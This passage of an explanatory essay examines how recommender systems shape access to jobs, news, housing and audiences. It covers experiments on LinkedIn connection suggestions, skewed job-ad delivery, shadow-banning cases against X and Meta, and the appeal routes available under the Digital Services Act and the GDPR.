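Job seekers will have to wait for the protection. A compromise reached in May 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and the EU adopted the change on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

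Mike credits the legal scholar Claudio Sarra with identifying a further complication. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A company that follows the AI Act could therefore deprive people of their GDPR right to contest the decision and leave them with a narrower right to an explanation. Sarra proposes disregarding human involvement unless a person specifically and demonstrably affected the individual decision, so watching a dashboard would not count.

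### LinkedIn's experiments on suggested contacts

A recommender can affect who gets a job even if it never shows job openings. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" seems harmless because it only suggests members to connect with. In *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (*Science*, 2022), Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues used experiments on this feature to test an old theory about how people find work.

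The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1973 that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends to job seekers. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while acquaintances bring information from elsewhere. The theory is hard to test by observation because people who have many acquaintances may also be more outgoing or ambitious.

LinkedIn's engineers randomly gave members different versions of the algorithm that suggests new connections. Some versions suggested more people who shared few contacts with the member, and others suggested more people who shared many. The experiments ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new connections and started about 600,000 new jobs. Because the versions were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute differences in job changes to the suggestions.

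When the researchers measured tie strength by the number of shared contacts, moderately weak ties helped people move to new jobs more than very strong or very weak ones did. When they measured it by how much two people interacted, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties were more useful in more digital industries, and strong ties in less digital ones.

The 600,000 figure includes every new job the researchers counted, and most of those people would presumably have found work with any version. The experiments also do not show whether total employment rose. If a suggested contact helps one member get a job, another applicant, who may not even use LinkedIn, may miss out on it.

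Still, a change that engineers could have made simply to increase the number of connections also affected people's careers. Members who received less useful suggestions had no way of knowing it. Choosing a setting is harder because industries differ, and one that suits software developers may be worse for people in less digital work. An operator that measured only accepted invitations would miss these effects on careers.

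### Who sees a job advert?

An employer chooses the audience for a job advert, such as adults in Chicago, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees it. The advert can therefore reach mostly men even if the employer chose an audience with equal numbers of men and women.

An example with invented numbers shows why. An employer wants to advertise for mechanics to 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and can afford to show the advert 100,000 times. The platform predicts that 2% of the men and 1% of the women will click:

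| | Shown to men | Shown to women | Clicks by men | Clicks by women | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Most clicks | 100,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Showing the advert only to men gets the platform 500 more clicks, but it also hides the advert from 1,000 women who would have clicked on it. The prediction about each group is correct, and nobody told the system to exclude women. Real systems predict clicks for individuals, so they rarely produce such a complete split, but the incentive is the same.

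In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by buying different Facebook adverts with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

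Differences in who sees a job advert might reflect who is qualified for the job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore compared pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers were more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart advert. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn, which suggests that platforms can avoid it.

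Prices can also skew an audience. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019, *Algorithmic Bias?*) ran an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but it reached over 20% more men than women. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. The researchers concluded that other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that looks for the cheapest views shows the advert to more men. An operator could remove every prediction about men's and women's interests and still have this problem.

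In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Meta was responsible for sex discrimination in how Facebook delivered job adverts. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither equality body can impose a binding order, but their reasoning matters because they found discrimination in the pattern of delivery, without identifying a woman who had missed a particular job.

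In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing adverts. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with the wider audience the advertiser selected, then adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated ethnicity. Meta said it would extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit. The system works without anyone reviewing individual adverts, but it can correct only the differences it measures, so older people or people with disabilities might still miss out.

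### What a news feed leaves out

A missing news story rarely changes one reader's life, so omitting it would seldom meet the threshold in Article 22. But feedback works even less well for news than for jobs. A reader can press "Not interested" on a story in the feed but can't respond to one that the feed never showed. Somebody who can't find a job at least knows that something is missing, while a reader who hasn't heard about a council's plan for a landfill site has no reason to look for it.

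In the 2023 experiment on X, posts from news organisations made up a much smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Users of the algorithmic feed could not have noticed this by scrolling, because both feeds looked full.

The landfill example also shows why the number of people who depend on one system matters more for news. Suppose 10,000 residents use the same app and each independently has a 99% chance of missing the story. About 100 people still see it, and one of them will probably object before the deadline. But if the app ranks local politics so low that every resident misses the story, nobody objects and the town loses its chance to respond, even though each resident missed only one story.

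The Digital Services Act suits this problem better than Article 22 because it makes large platforms assess risks to civic discourse as a whole. It also gives their users the alternative of a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Amsterdam court that ordered Meta to remember people's choice of feed linked that choice to their freedom to gather information.

The EDPB wants to make this route easier. Its factsheet (EDPB, 2025) recommends that large platforms show the profiled and non-profiled options equally when someone first uses the service. Under the draft guidelines, a platform could use the profiled feed only after the user had chosen it, and would have to stop collecting data for the profile while the non-profiled feed was on. This would go further than the Digital Services Act. Meta responded that neither the Act nor the GDPR contains such requirements.

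An operator could also make omissions visible. A feed could end with a link to the posts it left out that day from followed accounts, grouped by subject. The operator could also publish how much local news was available and how much of it people saw. Most readers would ignore both, but it would take only a few journalists or councillors to notice that the landfill story had disappeared.

### Does every ordering make a decision?

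Some people object that this reasoning would apply to every list, because every list puts something first. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so an outlet with 50 posts a day gets ten times as many places as one with five. Somebody who opens the app at breakfast mostly sees overnight posts. An alphabetical list of plumbers favours names that start with A. The EDPB acknowledges that the order of content usually reflects the provider's criteria, and gives the example of a shop that lists its bestsellers first without using any personal data.

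The objection is correct about selection, so the test must be whether a person loses something important and has no practical way to find it. A chronological feed can fail this test too. A tenant who works nights may miss every flat that a landlord lists at nine in the morning and lets by noon.

A related objection concerns editorial freedom. Newspaper editors leave out most of the day's events, and few people want the government to review their choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most US Supreme Court justices said that platforms engage in protected expression when they compile feeds by their own standards. They left open whether the same protection applies to an algorithm that responds only to how users behave.

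This is a strong argument against a law that dictates which stories platforms rank first, since a government could use such a law to bury criticism. It is weaker against rules that let readers choose another order or require operators to disclose what their ranking does. A newspaper's critics can also buy the same front page as everyone else and point out what is missing, but nobody outside the company can see all the millions of personalised front pages a feed produces in a day.

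Editorial freedom is an even weaker justification for controlling who sees job vacancies. An operator may want to promote certain political opinions, but it would struggle to explain what opinion it was expressing by showing fewer mechanic jobs to women.

### When the assistant buys or books

Suppose the grocery shop offers an assistant that orders the weekly shopping by itself, using the same model as the recommender. It buys 50 items a week and gets 2% of them wrong, which is one item. When the shop only made suggestions, the customer noticed nine out of ten mistakes before buying, and so bought one wrong item every ten weeks. With the assistant, the customer gets one every week, ten times as many, even though the model is just as accurate.

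Automatic purchases also make sales a less reliable sign of what customers want, because the customer no longer chooses each item. If the assistant chooses the lemonade and the shop records the sale as a success, the model learns from its own decisions. The shop should instead count what customers keep, return or remove from the next order, though some will keep lemonade they didn't want rather than send it back.

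Customers also see fewer alternatives when an assistant books for them. A search might show 20 of a city's 300 hotels, while the assistant shows only the hotel it booked. If it receives a commission from some hotels, the customer cannot easily tell whether a cheaper room was available.

Whether the customer can undo an action depends on what the assistant bought. EU consumer law generally gives people 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but not for food that spoils quickly or a hotel room on a specific date. The AEPD similarly notes that when somebody is about to board a flight or enter an event, an automated decision may take effect before a person can intervene.

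A sensible rule would let the assistant act alone when the purchase is cheap and returnable, and make it ask first otherwise. For instance, it could reorder washing powder without approval but show the customer a hotel's price, cancellation terms and two alternatives before booking. The rule would also need to limit monthly spending as well as the price of each purchase, because an assistant with only a $20 limit per purchase can still spend $600 in a month by making one purchase a day.

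### The cases compared

The table applies the five tests to the user of each system. People and firms whose work or property is ranked, such as musicians and landlords, may have much more to lose.

| | How much does the outcome matter? | Can users see what is missing? | Other routes | How many depend on one system? | Suggests or acts? | Decision about access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Music** | Very little | No | Search, radio, friends | Millions | Often acts, by playing the next song | No |
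| **Groceries** | Little, except for allergies and diet | Mostly | Search, other shops | One shop's customers | Suggests | Rarely |
| **Short video** | Little for one clip, more for a long run | No | Search, other apps | Millions | Acts, by playing the next clip | Rarely for one clip; possibly for a lasting pattern |
| **News** | Little for one story, more before a vote or deadline | No | Outlets' own sites, broadcasts, non-profiled feeds | Millions | Suggests | Yes, when the same omission affects a whole community |
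| **Jobs** | A great deal | No | Other sites, employers, personal contacts | Millions on the largest sites | Suggests | Yes, when a profile repeatedly hides suitable vacancies |
| **Housing** | A great deal | No | Other sites, estate agents | Much of a city | Suggests | Yes, especially where flats go quickly |
| **Purchasing assistants** | Depends on the price and the product | Often only the chosen item | Buying directly | Depends on the assistant | Acts | Yes, when the purchase is expensive or final |

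## What recourse do the people being ranked need?

If a short-video feed never shows a particular baker's clips, the baker may lose an entire audience, while viewers lose almost nothing because other bakers' clips fill the space. Viewers' controls won't help the baker. "Not interested" only removes clips, and a chronological feed mostly helps creators the viewer already follows. The Dutch order that made Meta remember people's choice of feed also gave a right to viewers, who have no reason to use it on behalf of a stranger.

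The baker needs a way to challenge the ranking directly, and has to know that something happened before using it.

### Why a demotion can stay hidden

Demotion means showing an item or account to fewer people without removing it. People call it a shadow ban when the operator doesn't disclose it. Authors can see when a post has been removed, but a demoted post looks normal to them.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that anyone can check whether an account is missing from search results by searching for it. A partial demotion in a recommendation feed is much harder to prove, because views rise and fall even without one.

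Suppose the standard deviation of a creator's views per clip is as large as the average, which is plausible when a few clips do very well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in views, the creator would need about 390 clips from before the cut and 390 from after it. Someone who posts once a day would take more than a year to post that many clips after the cut. If the cut were 50%, about 63 clips from before and 63 from after would be enough, and posting the second set would take two months.

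### Mekić v. X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam with more than 20,000 followers on X, shared a comment criticising an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post linked to a news article and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection software flagged the post and hid his account and posts from search results, which he found out from other people.

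X did not notify him of the restriction. He asked for his data on 13 October, after other users said they couldn't find him. Three days later X reviewed the restriction, decided it was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. In January 2024 he learned which post had caused the restriction.

Mekić represented himself in two cases at the Amsterdam District Court, which ruled on them a day apart in July 2024. The 5 July ruling concerned the Digital Services Act and his contract with X. X argued that being findable in search was not an essential part of its service, and that a clause in its terms allowed it to change what users could do. The court found the clause unfair and not binding on him. Leerssen reports that the court also observed that Mekić's followers were a small fraction of X's roughly 64 million users, which suggests that reaching the rest matters.

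The court treated the removal from search as a restriction of visibility, so X owed Mekić a clear and specific statement of reasons. According to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), X's first two replies were too vague to meet this requirement. The court ordered X to give Mekić a proper point of contact and to pay him $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days he was hidden. It did not order an explanation, because X had provided one by then.

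The other ruling, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), dealt with the GDPR and went further. The court treated the restriction as a decision made by software alone. X objected that people had set the software's parameters, an argument Foodinho had tried in Italy. The judge replied that the test was whether a person took part in the decision to restrict this account. A later review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

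The court also found the effect serious enough for Article 22. Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court also considered harm that the decision could have caused, saying that a link with child abuse could have grave consequences. If X had reported him to NCMEC, an American child protection organisation, he might have been refused entry to the United States. X denied making a report, and the court found too little evidence that it had.

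The Amsterdam District Court faulted X for failing to tell Mekić when it restricted his account, which would have let him object. It did not fault X for restricting the account while it investigated. The court gave X a month to explain the decision and hand over his data, including any reputation scores and labels on his account and the account's record in Guano, X's internal log of every action taken on an account. X would owe €4,000 for each day of delay.

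X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalties. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that the court declined because X could have complied but chose to provide only limited information. Mekić had told X that he would not collect the penalties for the time being.

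X also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered it to disclose nearly all of them. The judges had read the full notes and weighed each claim of secrecy separately, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could not explain, for example, why showing this user the adult-content labels on his own account would help anyone evade its systems. The court kept the daily penalty and set no maximum (Swissinfo's *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos*).

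The dispute over explaining the five-day restriction took two and a half years. Few creators could keep that up, even with a good case, and they can't count on a regulator to do it for them. In March 2025, the Dutch consumer and market authority (ACM) rejected Mekić's request for enforcement against X. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice told members of parliament that the ACM may take a pending civil case into account when it decides whether to act. Going to court may therefore make the regulator less likely to step in.

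### The politician in Ghent

A Belgian court had ruled on a longer demotion a month before the Amsterdam decisions. In early 2021 Meta restricted the Facebook page of Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing politician, citing hate speech and other violations. It deleted posts, attached warnings and showed the page's posts that weren't paid ads to fewer people.

*Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) explains that on 3 June 2024 the Ghent Court of Appeal found the shadow ban serious enough for the GDPR's ban on automated decisions to apply, because it limited the politician's ability to spread his message. The court did not consider the deletions and warnings serious enough. This reverses the usual ranking of penalties, which treats deletion as harsher than demotion. Demoting a page affects everything its owner publishes, rather than a single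 post.

The court accepted that Meta could in principle use automated decisions to enforce its contract with users. But Meta had not met the conditions for doing so, because no person had taken part in this decision and Vandendriessche had no way to contest it. The court also noticed that Meta had demoted his unpaid posts but not his paid adverts, which gave the impression that it imposed only penalties that cost it nothing.

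He had bought adverts to reach people who already followed him. The court made Meta pay for those from 2021 and recognised that the warnings had probably damaged his reputation. Leerssen gives the total as €27,279.03, compared with $1.87 for Mekić, which was all Mekić had asked for.

Vandendriessche lost on his claim that the shadow ban had continued after 2021, which he based on his reach still being well below its 2020 level. Meta replied that reach depends on what a page posts, how often, and how followers react, and that a platform-wide change in 2021 had reduced the distribution of social content. The court found this persuasive. Even a politician with lawyers and years of figures could not show whether Meta was still punishing him or his posts were simply ranking low.

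### A penalty or a low rank?

The Digital Services Act gives people rights when a platform restricts their content, but hardly any when a model ranks it low. Article 17 applies when a platform restricts something because it considers it illegal or against its rules. If a baker's clip gets a low score because the model predicts that few people will finish it, the baker gets no explanation.

| What happened | Does the platform owe a statement of reasons? |
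|---|---|
| Software hides an account from search because a post seems to break the rules | Yes |
| A moderator lowers a video's rank because it breaks the rules | Yes |
| The model predicts that viewers will skip a video | No |
| Engineers change a weight, and all cooking videos lose a third of their views | No |

The distinction is justified because a reviewer can decide whether a post broke a rule, but not whether a biscuit belongs in the first row or the fifth. A feed also makes billions of ranking decisions, and someone always comes last because raising one item pushes others down.

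But an operator can often get the same result either way. If it wants to show less political content, it can demote particular accounts for breaking a rule, or it can give all political posts less weight. Account holders have a right to be told why only in the first case, though a campaign group may lose as many readers in the second.

The grocery shop's biscuit maker has even less protection. If the grocer buys the biscuits and resells them, the shop isn't a platform hosting other people's content, so the Digital Services Act gives the maker no right to complain about how the shop ranks its biscuits.

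People with a low rank could still use limited recourse that leaves the order to the model. The shop could let suppliers check the facts behind a ranking, such as whether the software wrongly lists a product as out of stock or has filed oat biscuits under pet food. It could also warn them when a product suddenly loses most of its views and say whether a change to the ranking formula caused the drop. Staff would then investigate a few sharp drops rather than every supplier's request for the top rank.

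### From explanation to outside review

For penalties, the Digital Services Act provides three steps:

1. The platform sends a statement of reasons under Article 17. It must say what the restriction is, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* notes that this duty applies whether software or a person made the decision, whereas the GDPR's ban covers only automated ones.
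2. The affected person can complain to the platform free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. Under Article 20, the platform must reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be wrong. It may use software to handle complaints, but qualified staff must supervise, and the platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone.
3. The person can take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform, and the person can still go to court.

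This puts a person back into the process, but only for the decisions that somebody contests. X's figures show how much work that saves. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, added up the measures X reported for the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025. X took 4,532,028 measures under its own rules and 1,506 on legal grounds. If each review took five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 378,000 hours. Reviewing only a contested 1% would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly four full-time employees for the six months.

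The saving depends on the first step. If X sends no statement, hardly anyone complains, and the reviewers have nothing to do.

The speed of an appeal matters as much as access to one. Suppose a clip gets half of its remaining views each day. A restriction of five days, the length of Mekić's, would remove 97% of those views, and if a dispute body ruled for the creator after 90 days, there would be almost none left to recover. For content that ages this fast, a platform would have to review complaints within hours or make up for mistakes by giving the creator's next clips extra exposure.

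### Meta's appeal form

People who complain also need a way to explain why they think a decision was wrong. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (24 October 2025), the European Commission said that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. EUbusiness reported that the appeal systems seemed to offer no way to add an explanation or supporting evidence. Mekić could not have used such a system to explain that he was criticising a law, and the reviewer would have had little more information than the software.

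European Commission officials said they had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, and that people whose Facebook page had been blocked found it very hard to appeal (heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*). Meta disagreed that it had broken the law (RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*).

The Commission later made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding and closed this part of the investigation without having to decide who was right. The commitments give Meta four months to add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. These changes will not help users who don't know that there is anything to appeal. The Commission is still investigating the visibility of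 political content on Meta's platforms.

### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms and dispute bodies publish how often they overturn decisions, and it is tempting to read the figure as an error rate. It mostly reflects who complains. Suppose a platform demotes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly, and its reviewers judge every complaint correctly:

| Who complains | Complaints | Reversals | Reversal rate |
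|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the wrongly demoted, 1% of the rest | 1,950 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 20% of the wrongly demoted, 30% of the rest, because spammers automate their appeals | 29,500 | 1,000 | 3% |
| The platform notifies nobody, and 25 wrongly demoted people find out | 25 | 25 | 100% |

The software is wrong 5% of the time in every row. A high reversal rate may mean that the software is bad or that only people with strong cases complain. A low rate may mean that the software is good, that spammers file many of the complaints, or that reviewers defer to the software. The number of reversals can also mislead, since the secretive platform in the last row reverses only 25 decisions.

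Cases that reach an outside body have gone through another selection, because the people who bring them know the body exists and think a dispute lasting months is worth the trouble. These people are more likely to run a business or a campaign than to share personal photos. If the body overturns half of its cases, that is weak evidence about the millions of decisions it never reviews.

In the first two rows, 4,000 wrongly demoted posts stay demoted because their authors never complain. An operator could publish its reversal rate alongside the error rate from a random sample of demotions.

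### Does explaining demotions help spammers?

Platforms have a serious objection to telling users that a post was demoted and why, because a spammer who learns this can change the wording and try again. Without notice, a shadow-banned spammer may waste weeks posting to nobody. Honest users may also be a small minority of those who would get an explanation, since about 97% of the measures that X reported for the Netherlands concerned spam and platform manipulation.

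X made this argument in Mekić's case. Irion and colleagues replied in an unpaid expert opinion that Guano records the results of moderation, such as which label the software applied, and not the logic behind them. People already expect X to look for the term "child pornography", so confirming it would reveal little. Modern detection usually involves much more than a list of words and changes constantly, so a spammer would need a great many records to reconstruct it, and those records would soon be out of date. X can also ask for proof of identity when it has reason to doubt who is requesting data, and people who run fake accounts would rather not give it.

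Article 17 already allows for some of the problem by requiring no statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which should cover much of the spam. This exception would not cover a troll who harasses people for political reasons and sells nothing. Leerssen considers the danger mostly theoretical for now, because the large platforms explain far too little. He suggests that if the duty to explain became too heavy, courts could exempt the least important restrictions or interpret the spam exception more broadly.

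Irion and colleagues also argue that bad actors can already find out whether a platform has restricted them, for instance by searching for their own accounts. This is true for search but less convincing for feeds, where a partial demotion is hard to detect. Even in feeds, secrecy hinders honest people more than bad actors. The creator who needs 390 clips to notice a 20% cut will wait more than a year, while a spammer with 1,000 accounts can post that many in an afternoon.

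The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a practical compromise by considering what each detail would reveal. It let X withhold employees' names, which Mekić had not wanted anyway, and the exact times of automated actions, because people who run bots could use those times to learn how fast the defences react. X only has to disclose the day it acted, which is enough for a user to connect a restriction with a post.
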